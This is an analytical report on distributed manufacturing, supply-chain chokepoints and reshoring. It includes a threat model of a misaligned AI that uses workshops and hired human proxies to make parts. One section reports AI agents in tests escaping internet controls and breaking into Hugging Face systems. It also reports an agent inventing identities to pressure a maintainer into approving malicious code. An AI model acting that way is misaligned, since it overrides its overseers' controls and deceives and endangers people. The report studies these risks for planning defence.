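# Distributed and local manufacturing: protection against supply disruption and the risk of misuse by a hostile AI

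## What spreading production means and what it is meant to withstand

Distributed manufacturing means making the same good at many separate sites instead of at one or a few large ones. Since the Industrial Revolution, most manufacturers have concentrated production, because a large plant with standard tasks makes goods more cheaply than scattered craftsmen can. *Distributed Manufacturing*, a discussion paper by Srai, Kumar and colleagues that grew out of a workshop of 18 experts, says the lower prices came with slow supply chains and factories far from the people who use their goods. Newer production methods let small sites repeat a process reliably, which has revived interest in distributed manufacturing.

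A government or private funder considering paying for more production sites needs to ask whether they would make society harder to cripple, and who else could use them. The second question arises because a general-purpose machine that makes pump parts can also make weapon parts, and because AI systems have begun to buy goods and hire people with little human supervision.

According to Srai and colleagues, modern distributed manufacturing differs from old craft work in its consistency. A good artisan could make the same product repeatedly, but artisans in different towns were unlikely to make identical ones. Today a digital design and a controlled process hold much of the know-how, so people at many sites can make the same part. Keeping quality equal still takes effort, and for therapies made from a patient's own cells, Srai and colleagues list the cost and difficulty of doing so at several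 sites among the significant barriers.

Separate sites can also have the same owner. Automation Alley, a manufacturing association in Michigan, describes a model in which a multinational company spreads its production closer to its customers but keeps control of every site. One bankruptcy or one stolen administrator password could then stop production at all of them.

### One pump seal, three remedies

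People use the term "distributed manufacturing" loosely for three remedies that change different things. To see how they differ, suppose that a country's waterworks all use one type of pump seal, the part that keeps liquid from leaking out where a pump's shaft enters its casing, and that a single plant abroad makes all of these seals.

Reshoring means moving production back to the country that uses the goods. If a company closes its foreign plant and opens one at home, an export ban or a blocked port can no longer cut off the finished seals. But the country still relies on one plant, and a fire there would stop supply just as a fire at the foreign plant would have. Reshoring increases the number of plants only if the foreign one stays open.

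Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, means building a part layer by layer from a digital design. ISO/ASTM's *Additive manufacturing* (2021), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, uses the term for all technologies that "successively join material to create physical objects as specified by 3D model data". The formal definition, which OPC Foundation's *Additive Manufacturing* reproduces, contrasts this with subtractive methods, which cut a part out of a larger piece, and formative ones, such as casting and pressing. The definition does not mention location, so a company can adopt additive manufacturing without adding production sites, for example by putting a hundred printers in one hall.

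Printing can make it easier for a second maker to step in. Seapower (2026) reports a case close to the imagined one, involving a metal seal housing that helps keep a ship watertight below the waterline and needs regular replacement because it corrodes. The old method required long machining, wasted much of the metal and suffered from supply delays. The new method is laser powder bed fusion, in which a laser melts thin layers of metal powder, and either a Navy centre or any qualified vendor can now make the housing. A printer alone would not have created these extra sources, because the Navy also had to be willing to accept parts from more than one qualified maker.

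Local fabrication means making goods near their users in small workshops with general-purpose machines. *SERMC Delivers Cost and Schedule Savings with 3D Printing* (Curtis, 2025) describes how a US Navy maintenance centre replaced the cooling rotor of a chilled-water pump on a destroyer without waiting the weeks or months that a conventional order takes. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, the Navy's supply system does not sell the six-blade rotor separately, so the usual course was to buy a whole new pump. The workshop instead printed the rotor from a strong, heat-resistant plastic. In 2020, a hospital in Brescia, in northern Italy, was running out of ventilator valves, and its normal suppliers could not keep up. *The Promise of Self-Sufficient Production*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts how Isinnova, a local firm, took the valve's design from an existing piece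 and printed hundreds of copies. Both examples are successes with small parts, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

A workshop also needs feedstock, which is the powder, filament, resin or metal stock that a machine turns into parts. If every town prints its own seals from a powder that one foreign mill supplies, the mill becomes a chokepoint, meaning a supplier, component or site that users cannot replace in time. There is little evidence on how common this is. Members of a research network cited by Srai and colleagues named "material supply chain issues" among the obstacles to spreading production through 3D printing, but did not quantify them. MIT Sloan Management Review defines even "self-sufficient production" as producing locally while connecting globally, and the makers it describes used those global connections to identify suitable medical-grade materials.

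The remedies can overlap. Moving work from a foreign plant to a printer in a domestic workshop combines all three. For each proposal, a funder still has to ask how many places could make the seal afterwards and what those places would all depend on.

### Stock, spare capacity and the cause of the disruption

Stock is finished seals on a shelf. Spare capacity is the ability to make more seals than the country now uses or buys from that source. It consists of available machines, trained people and feedstock, so a workshop already running day and night has no spare capacity.

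A supply disruption causes a shortage when the time to recover is longer than the time to survive. Time to survive is how long users can continue on stocks and substitutes after a supplier stops. Time to recover is how long the supplier or its replacement needs to restore output.

Some invented figures show how stock and capacity work together. Suppose the waterworks use 1,000 seals a month and have 3,000 in store, no other seal will fit, and the foreign plant stops for nine months. The store runs out after three months, and the waterworks go short of 6,000 seals over the remaining six. If workshops inside the country can make 500 a month from the first day, the store lasts six months and the shortage falls to 1,500 seals over the last three. To avoid any shortage, the country would need 9,000 seals in store without the workshops and 4,500 with them. If the workshops take two months to start,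 it would need 5,500, because the store must supply all 1,000 seals a month until then.

Stockpiles help immediately but run out, while production capacity takes time to start but can continue as long as it has inputs. *The US Is Not Built For War Or Peace*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute commentary, emphasizes the value of capacity. It calls stockpiles "static" and argues that emergency measures can raise output only when there is existing capacity to expand. Its main example is artillery ammunition during the war in Ukraine. Funding was available, but expanding US production took years because of a lack of explosive materials, equipment and trained workers. The commentary argues for industrial policy and may be too critical of stockpiles. In the seal example, workshops without a stockpile would leave half the pumps unserved from the first month.

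How much protection a given number of sites offers depends on what stops them. FPRI's list of shocks includes pandemics, wars, cyber incidents and supply chains used as weapons, but random and deliberate disruptions call for different reasoning. A random disruption, such as a flood or a broken furnace, occurs regardless of how much harm it will do. In a deliberate disruption, somebody chooses the target and the timing, watches the result and can try again.

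Suppose two plants each have a 1 in 20 chance of a long stoppage in a given year (again an invented figure). If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both stop in the same year is 1 in 400, and with a third plant the chance of losing all three is 1 in 8,000. This calculation doesn't hold against an attacker who wants to stop every plant, because the attacker will look for whatever the plants share. If they run the same control software, one flaw in it may be enough. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or fault stops many sites at once because they share something. It can also happen by accident, as when a regional power cut darkens every workshop in the area, but an attacker can cause it deliberately and may wait until the store is low. A record of past fires and floods therefore helps a planner estimate the risk of accidental stoppages but is of little use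 for estimating the risk of an attack.

### An attacker with few machines

The attacker is a misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It can attack computers, buy things and recruit people, but it owns no factory and controls few robots, so it must rely on humans and human-owned equipment for anything it wants done in the physical world.

Attacking computers is the easiest of a hostile AI's abilities to picture, because AI models have already done it. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had acted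 outside their remit on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one agent that invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. Both groups of agents had reduced safeguards and were trying to complete a test task, so the incidents show an ability to trespass but not a lasting hostile aim. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

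AI agents already buy goods and hire people for ordinary businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports on Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run shops and cafés. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers. Most of this rests on the company's own account. In a trial with about 25 journalists, the agent received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It also refused to buy firearms, which is reassuring about that system, but an AI with other goals might agree to buy them.

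The agents cannot stock shelves, so the shops employ people for the physical work. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* observes that AI models remain largely unable to act on the physical world themselves. It gives the example of an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer was low and paid a person to deliver more.

A human proxy is a person who acts for an AI, knowingly or not, whether for pay, from conviction or because the AI has deceived them. The best evidence on paid proxies comes from RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks visible there on one day that month. Posters used a software connection rather than the ordinary web page for 99 of them (32.7%), and the median pay was $25 per worker. The site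 labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software connection, so workers could not reliably tell who the employer was.

A person may have been behind any of the 99 posts, as Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge. The tasks drew more than 50,000 applications, but 35 of the 37 marked as completed recorded no worker hired. The two researchers identified six categories of abuse, including opening accounts under false pretences and manipulating social media, but none involves making an object. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) later reported that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the platform's own count, which includes the article's author, who joined mostly out of curiosity. Plenty of people will therefore offer to work for an AI, but nobody has yet shown that an AI can direct them through a job as demanding as running a workshop.

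### The hope and the worry

Spreading the production of essential goods across many sites is meant to ensure that the loss of any one plant could not bring a society down. An attacker would have to stop dozens of sites instead of one, and would risk discovery at each. Towns cut off from a distant supplier could keep making what they need, and surviving workshops could take over orders from those that were lost. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a political case for this approach in his essay *d/acc* (2025), which favours technologies that strengthen defence without giving more power to a central authority.

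A hostile AI without a factory could send a design to one of these same workshops, pay by bank transfer and have a human proxy collect the parts. Neither the machine's operator nor the proxy would need to know what the parts are for. More workshops would give the AI more operators to deceive and more places to try if one refuses an order. The parts might go into weapons or robots. Robots would reduce the AI's need for human workers and bring it closer to what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could maintain and expand their own hardware and energy supply without human labour. How much this risk should count against a new workshop depends on the workshop's uplift, which is how much it adds to what the AI could do without it, for instance by ordering the same parts from an existing commercial machine shop.

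## Finding the weak points, and choosing between reshoring, more suppliers and stocks

A funder with a limited budget should first protect the inputs whose loss would do the most harm, and price is a poor guide to finding them. In a three-year project at Ford, described in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2015) simulated the loss of 4,534 supplier sites and Ford plants, one at a time. At the time of the analysis, losing any one of 2,773 sites would not have reduced Ford's vehicle output, while losing any one of 408 others would have caused very heavy losses. The size of the loss had no correlation with how much Ford spent at the site. For example, many vehicles depended on a cheap sensor to which Ford's buyers had given little attention.

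### Mapping a supply chain

Ford has up to ten tiers of suppliers between its own plants and its raw materials. Its managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of the direct suppliers alone, more than 4,000 sites, would take two or three years and be out of date by the time it was finished. Such an analysis starts by estimating how likely each kind of disruption is. Simchi-Levi and colleagues instead calculated the effect of losing each site, whatever the cause, and left the probabilities for later.

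This also suits a planner worried about deliberate attacks, since nobody can estimate their probability. The planner needs only stock levels and weekly orders to work out what would happen if a factory stopped.

A government can follow much the same procedure for an essential good:

1. List what the makers of the good need, then what their suppliers need, as far back as the suppliers will reveal. In the car industry they have been reluctant to reveal much, so the list will thin out after the first tier.
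2. For each input, ask who else could supply it, how soon and in what quantity, and whether a different part or material would do.
3. Calculate the time to survive, assuming that managers make the best use of the remaining stock and capacity.
4. Estimate the time to recover.
5. Compare the two. If the time to recover is longer, the difference is the period for which users have no cover.

Supply can recover before the damaged site is repaired. SCDigest explains that if another plant can replace the lost volume within a few weeks by adding a second shift, the time to recover is those few weeks, however long the repairs take. A second supplier can therefore protect users even if it does nothing to help the first supplier recover.

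Suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they would recover. Simchi-Levi and colleagues therefore calculated survival times first, using inventories and known alternative sources. If a site's users could manage without it for a year, an error of a few weeks in its recovery estimate hardly matters. Many of Ford's suppliers had survival times of less than a week, so Ford needed to question those suppliers' recovery estimates closely.

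According to Supply Chain Dive, Simchi-Levi considers a 60-week survival time far more than companies typically need, so the comparison can show where to cut stock as well as where to add it. Ford found more than 400 sites in its monitoring programme whose loss would hardly have mattered.

Governments can use trade statistics as a quicker first screen. OECD economists describe one in *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions*. They count a country as dependent on a partner for a product if the partner supplies at least 10% of its imports of that product and those imports score at least 0.2 on a concentration index. The index is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, so five equal suppliers give 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 and a single supplier gives 1. Most goods look reasonably safe on a similar measure of world exports. In 2017–19, only 52 of 4,839 traded products came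 from a single exporting country, and 72% of products scored 0.2 or lower.

Trade statistics can miss dependencies further back in the supply chain. In the OECD's example, a Korean computer monitor may need Chilean copper because Chinese manufacturers use it to wire the monitor's LEDs. Korea's import figures would not show this. Import figures also leave out chokepoints inside the country.

The Ford method will tend to understate the damage from losing a site, because it assumes that managers respond in the best possible way and that rerouting materials costs little. At Ford the researchers removed one site at a time, although the model can remove several at once. Someone planning against an attacker should also run it with both the main supplier and its most obvious replacement removed. The finished map would help an attacker choose targets, so it should be kept off any computer that an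 outsider could reach.

Some evidence suggests that the approach can predict real shortages. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague used it to forecast that factories in the US and Europe would start to slow down or close in mid-March as the pandemic disrupted their supplies. According to Purdue's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), news reports confirmed the forecast. But Purdue now employs Simchi-Levi. Lockdowns also began in Europe and the US at about the same time, so missing parts cannot have caused all the closures.

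### A gap of fourteen weeks

An invented example shows how the remedies compare. A country uses 100 dosing valves a week to control how much chlorine goes into water, and it has 600 in stock. A fire stops the only supplier for 20 weeks. The stock lasts six weeks, so the country is 1,400 valves short over the remaining 14.

| Change made before the fire | Store runs out after | Valves short |
|---|---|---|
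| None | 6 weeks | 1,400 |
| 1,400 more valves in store | 20 weeks | 0 |
| A standby supplier that can make 100 a week after eight weeks | 6 weeks | 200 |
| A second supplier that already makes half the valves and cannot make more | 12 weeks | 400 |
| A local workshop that makes 20 a week after three weeks | just under 7 weeks | 1,060 |
| All production moved to one domestic plant, which then has the fire | 6 weeks | 1,400 |

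Stockpiling looks best in the table because the example fixes the recovery at exactly 20 weeks. If repairs took 40 weeks, the country with 2,000 valves in store would be 2,000 short, while the one with the standby supplier would still be only 200 short. The standby supplier and 200 extra valves would close the gap in either case.

The workshop's value depends on who gets the valves. Suppose that waterworks need 20 of the 100 valves used each week, and that dairies and swimming pools use the rest. If the government reserves the whole store of 600 valves for waterworks from the first day, it will last them 30 weeks without the workshop. The workshop matters if the supplier never reopens, because it could keep supplying the waterworks for as long as it had feedstock. This assumes that the workshop can make safe valves, and workshops can make only some goods safely.

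A second supplier can be hard to get. Simchi-Levi and colleagues found this most difficult for parts on which a buyer spends little but whose loss would be very costly. A carmaker can press a seat maker to open a backup site because it is an important customer. It has no such leverage over the maker of a cheap sensor, and a few low-cost manufacturers may dominate the market for such parts. They suggest redesigning products around standard components, so that each supplier gets more business and the buyer can ask for a second site in return. A government could also pay a supplier to keep the second site ready.

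### Long chains, stocks and substitutes

The valve example treats the supplier as a single unit, but most goods pass through many firms. Feld and Barthelemy (2025), in *Critical demand in a stochastic model of flows in supply networks*, studied how much demand a network of firms can meet when each firm's capacity varies. In their model, each firm's capacity in each period is a random number between 0 and 1. A firm can produce no more than its own capacity or its scarcest input allows. Customers order the same amount every period, and unmet orders carry over. The critical demand is the level of orders above which the backlog keeps growing.

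Without stocks, a chain can produce only as much in each period as its weakest firm. If each firm's capacity is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the lowest of *N* capacities averages 1/(*N* + 1). A single firm can therefore sustain a demand of 1/2, but a chain of nine can sustain only 1/10, even though its firms have the same average capacity as the single firm.

Stocks let firms use the surplus from a good period in a bad one. In a simple chain, very large stocks bring the critical demand back towards 1/2. Feld and Barthelemy found that even small stocks help long chains considerably, so they recommend small stocks over just-in-time delivery. Once firms hold stocks, broad, short networks can sustain more demand than long, narrow ones. If several branches share one supplier, the network can produce no more than that supplier's average output divided by the number of branches.

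Hur, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience*, extended the model by varying how much each firm's capacity fluctuates and by letting some suppliers replace one another. They found that in a long chain, steadier firms can sustain more demand than firms with a higher average capacity but larger swings. Adding interchangeable suppliers raised the critical demand even when average capacity stayed the same and nobody held stock.

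Shortages are much less likely when suppliers are interchangeable. Suppose a bakery has two suppliers, each of which fails to deliver in one week out of ten, independently of the other. If both sell flour, the bakery gets no flour in 1 week out of 100. If one sells flour and the other yeast, the bakery lacks at least one of them in 19 weeks out of 100.

The same applies to spreading production over many sites. Ten workshops can substitute for one another if each makes whole valves, but if each carries out only one step, a stoppage at any one of them stops production. A proposal to pay for "ten new sites" could mean either, so a funder should ask which.

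These findings come from mathematics and simulation, and they apply better to everyday disruptions such as illness and machine maintenance than to a closure lasting months. Both models draw each firm's capacity independently, so they leave out common-cause failures. Feld and Barthelemy say future versions should include linked capacities, for instance through shared energy costs.

### What reshoring does in economic models

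The OECD's 2025 *Supply Chain Resilience Review* estimates that bringing supply chains back inside national borders would cut world trade by more than 18% and world output by more than 5%. Output would also become less stable in more than half of the economies analysed. In a speech at the launch, the OECD estimated that individual member countries would lose between 3.2% and 13.1% of GDP.

These figures match those in an earlier OECD policy brief, *Global value chains*, which describes the simulation in detail. Economists compared two versions of the world economy. One resembled the real economy during the pandemic. In the other, every country put a 25% tariff on all imports and subsidised its own farms, mines and factories with 1% of GDP, and companies found it harder to switch between suppliers in different countries. They then raised the cost of trade with each country in turn by 10% and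 measured how much output changed.

On average, GDP moved by 0.63% in the interconnected world and 1.03% in the localised one. Localisation made GDP less stable in 16 of the 22 countries and regions. The OECD attributes this to localised economies having fewer ways to adjust, because their own markets must absorb more of each shock.

The six exceptions were France, South Korea, Mexico, Turkey, the US and the Southeast Asian region. South Korea's output stabilised the most, varying by about three-quarters of a percentage point less, but its GDP was 7.4% lower. US output varied by roughly a fifth of a percentage point less, while GDP was 6.9% lower.

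The simulation is weaker evidence against a targeted programme. In its localised world, countries tax every import, whereas a funder who wants a second source of dosing valves would leave nearly all trade alone. Part of the loss of stability also comes from the economists' decision to halve the numbers that describe how readily buyers replace one country's products with another's. They did this because subsidies often come with conditions about buying at home, so a reshoring programme without such conditions might do less damage. GDP is also the wrong measure for essential goods. A country could run out of a cheap medicine for two months, with terrible results for its patients and almost no change in GDP.

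Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2021), in *Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic*, reached a similar conclusion for a different kind of shock. They modelled 64 countries, reducing the labour supply in each industry according to how much of the work people could do from home and how strict the country's lockdown was. About a quarter of the fall in output came through international supply chains. But cutting off trade in inputs in the model did not generally help countries, because their domestic suppliers faced lockdowns as well. Foreign suppliers could even reduce the fall in output for a country whose own lockdown was especially strict.

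In its *World Economic Outlook* of April 2022, the International Monetary Fund simulated a 25% cut in the labour supply of one large supplier country. The average economy lost 0.8% of its output, but buying from more suppliers in more countries reduced that loss by almost half. This diversification offered little protection when every country suffered the same shock at once.

Experience during the pandemic fits this. World Commerce Review's *Resilient global supply chains and implications for public policy* reports that restrictions on movement reduced output more in industries that relied on few supplying countries, and in those with few supplying firms. The number of firms is easy to overlook when the debate is about which country a good comes from.

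### Domestic chokepoints

The US has had two severe shortages of goods that it made mostly at home. One was of infant formula. American factories made nearly all the formula Americans bought, partly because tariffs and safety rules kept most foreign brands out, and four companies dominated the market. In February 2022 one of them, Abbott, closed its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after reports of bacterial infections in babies. By May parents in many states faced empty shelves, and the government was using military aircraft to bring formula from Europe. The plant reopened in early June, but storm flooding closed it again less than two weeks later.

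The second case involved bags of intravenous fluid. Baxter, a medical manufacturer, made about 60% of the US supply at one plant in North Carolina. In late September 2024, floods from Hurricane Helene shut the plant. Hospitals across the country rationed fluids and postponed some operations, and regulators let Baxter import fluids from its plants abroad.

A screen for foreign dependence would have rated both goods as safe. If planners applied the OECD's concentration index to plants instead of countries, the Baxter factory's 60% share alone would contribute 0.6² = 0.36, well above the 0.2 threshold. Foreign factories helped relieve both shortages, so a policy that had driven them out of business would have made the shortages worse. Two shortages are too few to show whether domestic plants fail more or less often than foreign ones, but they are a reason for funders to check how many plants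 make a good before paying to move any of them.

### Export bans as a test of reshoring

The economic models leave out the kind of disruption that supporters of reshoring fear most. In the OECD's simulation, trade becomes 10% more expensive, and the shocks are equally likely and independent. A government that imposes an embargo chooses goods that its target can't quickly replace, and it can cut off the supply for years. A planner can't learn much about embargoes or sabotage from an average over random cost increases.

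China's recent export controls are a better test of the embargo case. In December 2024 China banned exports to the US of very hard industrial materials and of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence equipment. American gallium buyers could not simply turn to the next-largest producer, because China accounted for 99% of world supply that year, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

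In April 2025 China also began to require licences to export seven rare earths to any country. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, among other things. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths but refined 91% of them. Refining is therefore the tighter chokepoint, because a country could open its own mine and still have to send the ore to China.

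The controls affected prices and trade. Gallium prices jumped after an earlier round of restrictions in 2023. China's rare-earth exports fell for three months in a row in 2025 before rising by 75% from September to October, according to the Spanish news agency EFE, in Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Price and trade data don't show how many factories had to stop, which we would need to know to compare survival and recovery times.

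In November 2025, China suspended the ban on exports to the US for one year. A year later it extended the suspension by just two months, to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need licences, and China still prohibits sales to the US military or for military purposes. An American maker of defence equipment therefore faces an embargo with no end date, and the suspended ban might return within weeks for a maker of phone chargers.

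For such materials, the time to recover is however long it takes to build refining capacity outside China, unless the Chinese government relents sooner. When the suspension began, Tom's Hardware reported that none of the Western projects would reach scale within 12 months, the length of the original suspension. The case for new capacity outside China is strong here because the gap could last for years and no existing supplier could fill it.

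It is less clear that the capacity must be at home. In its launch speech, the OECD recommended looking for new sources abroad, such as Latin America and Africa for minerals and India for medicines. A refinery in a friendly country would get around a Chinese ban as well as a domestic refinery would, and may cost less.

The foreign refinery must be independent of China, though. In October 2025, China announced a rule that would have required companies in other countries to get Chinese permission before exporting products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. China has suspended this rule too, currently until 10 January 2027. If it returned, a buyer's suppliers in five different countries might all need a licence from Beijing. A domestic magnet factory that used Chinese metal would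 be no safer, because China could withhold the metal.

Home production is worth its extra cost when an embargo threatens the supply of a good and every alternative foreign supplier depends on, or might give in to, the country imposing it. It also helps if war or blockade closes the sea routes to all foreign suppliers at once. Moving a factory home does not protect it from a hostile AI that attacks through the factory's computers. A second plant, at home or abroad, would help more.

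A suspension gives buyers time to build up stocks, the only remedy they can complete in a few months. It can also make a new refinery, the slower remedy, harder to finance. When Chinese metal returns to the market, its price is likely to fall, and the refinery's investors may lose the customers they were counting on. A government that wants the refinery in place before the next ban will probably have to promise to buy some of its output in years when Chinese metal is cheaper.

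## Judging which goods local machines can make

A workshop may copy the shape of a chlorine dosing valve within days and still be unable to make one a waterworks can safely use. The plastic has to resist chlorine, the moving parts have to fit, and somebody has to test and approve the valve. A funder therefore needs to know how much of the work a workshop can do itself, and whether it could deliver enough valves before users run short.

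### From design file to approved part

Printing starts with a digital model. A designer can draw one, or a technician can create one by measuring an existing part, as Isinnova did with the ventilator valve in Brescia. The measurements give the shape but not the grade of plastic or the pressure the part has to withstand, so the workshop must get these from the original maker or find them by testing. Software then slices the model into thin layers and plans the machine's path through each. The computers, the software and often the file itself come from outside, and anyone who tampers with the file can weaken every part printed from it.

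The cheapest printers use plastic filament. A motor pushes the filament through a hot nozzle, which builds the part layer by layer on a flat bed. Where the part overhangs, the printer adds a temporary support that a worker later removes. Novak, Loy and colleagues (2020), in *A quantitative analysis of 3D printed face shields and masks during COVID-19*, chose settings typical of a desktop machine costing under $1,000, with the nozzle at 235°C and layers 0.25 mm thick. The median headband height in their sample of face shields was 20 mm, which takes 80 layers at that thickness. Layers bond imperfectly, so a filament part tends to split along them, and small gaps can let air or water through. Resin printers, which harden a liquid with light, usually make smoother and tighter parts, but the resin costs more and may spoil in storage.

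Metal printing needs far more equipment. In laser powder bed fusion, the process used to make the US Navy's seal housing, a blade spreads a very thin layer of metal powder, a laser melts the powder in the shape of the part's cross-section, and the machine lowers the bed for the next layer. An inert gas such as argon fills the chamber because hot metal reacts with oxygen. A technician then heats the part in a furnace to relieve internal stresses, cuts it from the plate it is welded to, removes the supports and usually machines any surface that must fit against another part. Few towns could supply the powder, the gas or a replacement laser.

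The finishing may even happen in another country. Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2019), in *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?*, describe how Renishaw, a British engineering company, prints dental crowns and bridges from cobalt-chrome powder in runs of eight to ten hours. It then ships them to dental laboratories in Europe, where technicians add a layer of porcelain.

Computer-controlled cutting, or CNC machining, starts with a solid block and cuts away everything that isn't the part. It can't cut closed internal channels, but it makes parts more precisely than most printers, and it uses ordinary bar and plate whose strength the buyer already knows. Many pump and valve parts need it for their sealing surfaces, even if a printer made the rough shape. A CNC workshop still depends on outside suppliers for metal stock, electronic controllers, precision bearings and hard cutting tools, which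 wear out. It also needs a skilled machinist, so a funder can't set one up just by buying equipment.

Then somebody has to inspect the part. A worker can check a bracket by measuring it and hanging a weight from it, but finding pores inside a metal part takes X-ray scanning or destructive tests on samples from the same batch. The review *The Unprecedented Role of 3D Printing Technology in Fighting the COVID-19 Pandemic* warns that one digital model can produce parts that perform differently depending on the material, the printer and its settings. A waterworks that approves a valve from one workshop therefore can't assume that the same file will produce a good valve at another. For drinking water and medical equipment, a regulator may also have to approve the material and the maker, which can take longer than printing the part.

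### What a printed part costs

For small plastic parts, printing competes mainly with injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a steel mould. The mould is expensive, but each extra part costs little. Suppose, for illustration, that a mould costs $20,000 and each moulded part $0.50, while a printed part costs $8 however many the workshop makes. Moulding *n* parts then costs 20,000 + 0.5*n* dollars and printing them costs 8*n* dollars, so printing is cheaper for runs of up to about 2,670 parts.

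| Parts needed | Cost of moulding | Cost of printing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,050 | $800 |
| 2,667 | $21,334 | $21,336 |
| 100,000 | $70,000 | $800,000 |

Actual printing costs vary enough to move the break-even point by thousands of parts. In 2020 the public hospitals of Greater Paris set up an emergency printing centre. *Quality versus emergency* (Khonsari, Oranger and colleagues, 2022) gives prices for some of the breathing-hose fittings that the hospitals printed. A fitting cost €2 to €4 from a filament printer and €13 to €14 from a resin printer. If a printed part costs $3 in the example above, printing stays cheaper up to 8,000 parts. If it costs $14, moulding becomes cheaper at about 1,480.

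The comparison so far ignores time. According to Vernon, in *Manufacturing and the US Economy*, a blog essay, a mould can take months to create, although machining the steel may take only hours. Most of that time goes to design, testing and waiting. Suppose that the mould in the example takes eight weeks and that hospitals need 500 parts a week until it arrives. Printing those 4,000 parts costs $32,000, and moulding the other 96,000 costs $68,000 including the mould, for a total of $100,000. That is $30,000 more than moulding everything, but hospitals have parts during the eight-week wait. At three hours a part, nine printers running continuously could make the 500 parts needed each week.

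So a printer can be worth buying even for a good that a factory will always make more cheaply, provided that the factory is planned or under construction. The purchase is even easier to justify if the printer makes several products. Arbabian (2025), in *Strategic Adoption of 3D Printing in Multi-Product Supply Chains*, modelled a manufacturer that sells through a retailer and can choose whether to buy printers. In Arbabian's earlier single-product model, printing was not worthwhile if each part cost more to print than to make conventionally. With several products, printing could be worthwhile despite the higher unit cost, because the products share the machine. The main obstacle in the newer model is slow output when demand is high.

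### How many printers an emergency takes

A printer that takes three hours per part and never stops can make 240 parts in 30 days, so making 100,000 parts in that time would take about 417 printers. A single moulding machine that makes a part every 20 seconds would finish the same order in just over 23 days, once it had a mould.

But if printers run only 70% of the time and inspectors reject one part in ten, each printer yields about 151 good parts and the order needs 662 machines. Workers have to clear the beds, change the spools and repair breakdowns on all of them.

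The design matters as much as the number of machines. Novak and colleagues used print-planning software to estimate print times for 37 face-shield designs and 31 mask designs, without printing any of them. The median was 2 hours 15 minutes for a shield and 4 hours 29 minutes for a mask. At those speeds, making 100,000 shields in thirty days would take 313 printers running without pause, and making as many masks would take about 620. The fastest shield design took 46 minutes, which would cut the number of printers needed for shields from 313 to 107.

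The machines can run only so fast. *Optimization of community-led 3D printing for the production of protective face shields* reports that volunteers in Canada got stable results when the nozzle moved at 40 to 60 mm a second. At higher speeds, the frames overheated because the plastic had too little time to cool.

The Paris centre's output provides a check on these calculations. The centre had 60 professional printers, and five engineers kept it running day and night from April 2020. By November the hospitals had received about 40,000 pieces, or fewer than three per printer per day. A printer that never stopped would make eight three-hour parts a day. The lower figure doesn't measure downtime, because the pieces came from more than 200 designs, some of them probably large, and orders may have dried up between waves of infection. It is still a more realistic starting point for a planner than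 eight.

Counting only new printers may understate the available capacity. Vernon writes that workshops making parts in small numbers may use their machines only 10% to 20% of the time, though he cites no survey. A funder could pay these workshops to keep tested files and feedstock ready, which would cost less than equipping new ones. The workshops would still need operators for the extra shifts.

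### What printers delivered in 2020

The pandemic was the largest trial so far of emergency production on scattered printers. Nobody counted the total output, and many of the figures describe what producers intended to make. *3D Printing to Support the Shortage in Personal Protective Equipment* lists four million test swabs a week as the potential capacity of a consortium of four printing firms. Novak and colleagues mention a British firm's 7.6 million face shields, but that was the size of a contract with the National Health Service. Their largest figure for finished goods, about three million face shields printed to one American design, comes from the designers themselves.

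Swabs were among the clearer successes. A swab is small and has no moving parts, and laboratories can compare it directly with the commercial product. *A 3D-printed nasopharyngeal swab for COVID-19 diagnostic testing* describes a shared design that several US states adopted, with more than a million swabs going to Ohio alone. A hospital that printed this design itself tested it against its usual commercial swab, and the two gave the same result in 96.8% of comparisons, according to *Clinical Evaluation of In-House-Produced 3D-Printed Nasopharyngeal Swabs for COVID-19 Testing*.

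Ventilator parts were less successful. Many of the Paris fittings needed small vents to let the patient's exhaled breath escape, but had to be airtight everywhere else. Khonsari and colleagues tested them by pumping air through them under water. Air leaked through the walls of every uncoated filament-printed fitting, even where the walls were 2.3 mm thick. A sealant stopped the leaks but also clogged the vents, which would make patients rebreathe their own carbon dioxide, so neither the coated nor the uncoated fittings were fit for use.

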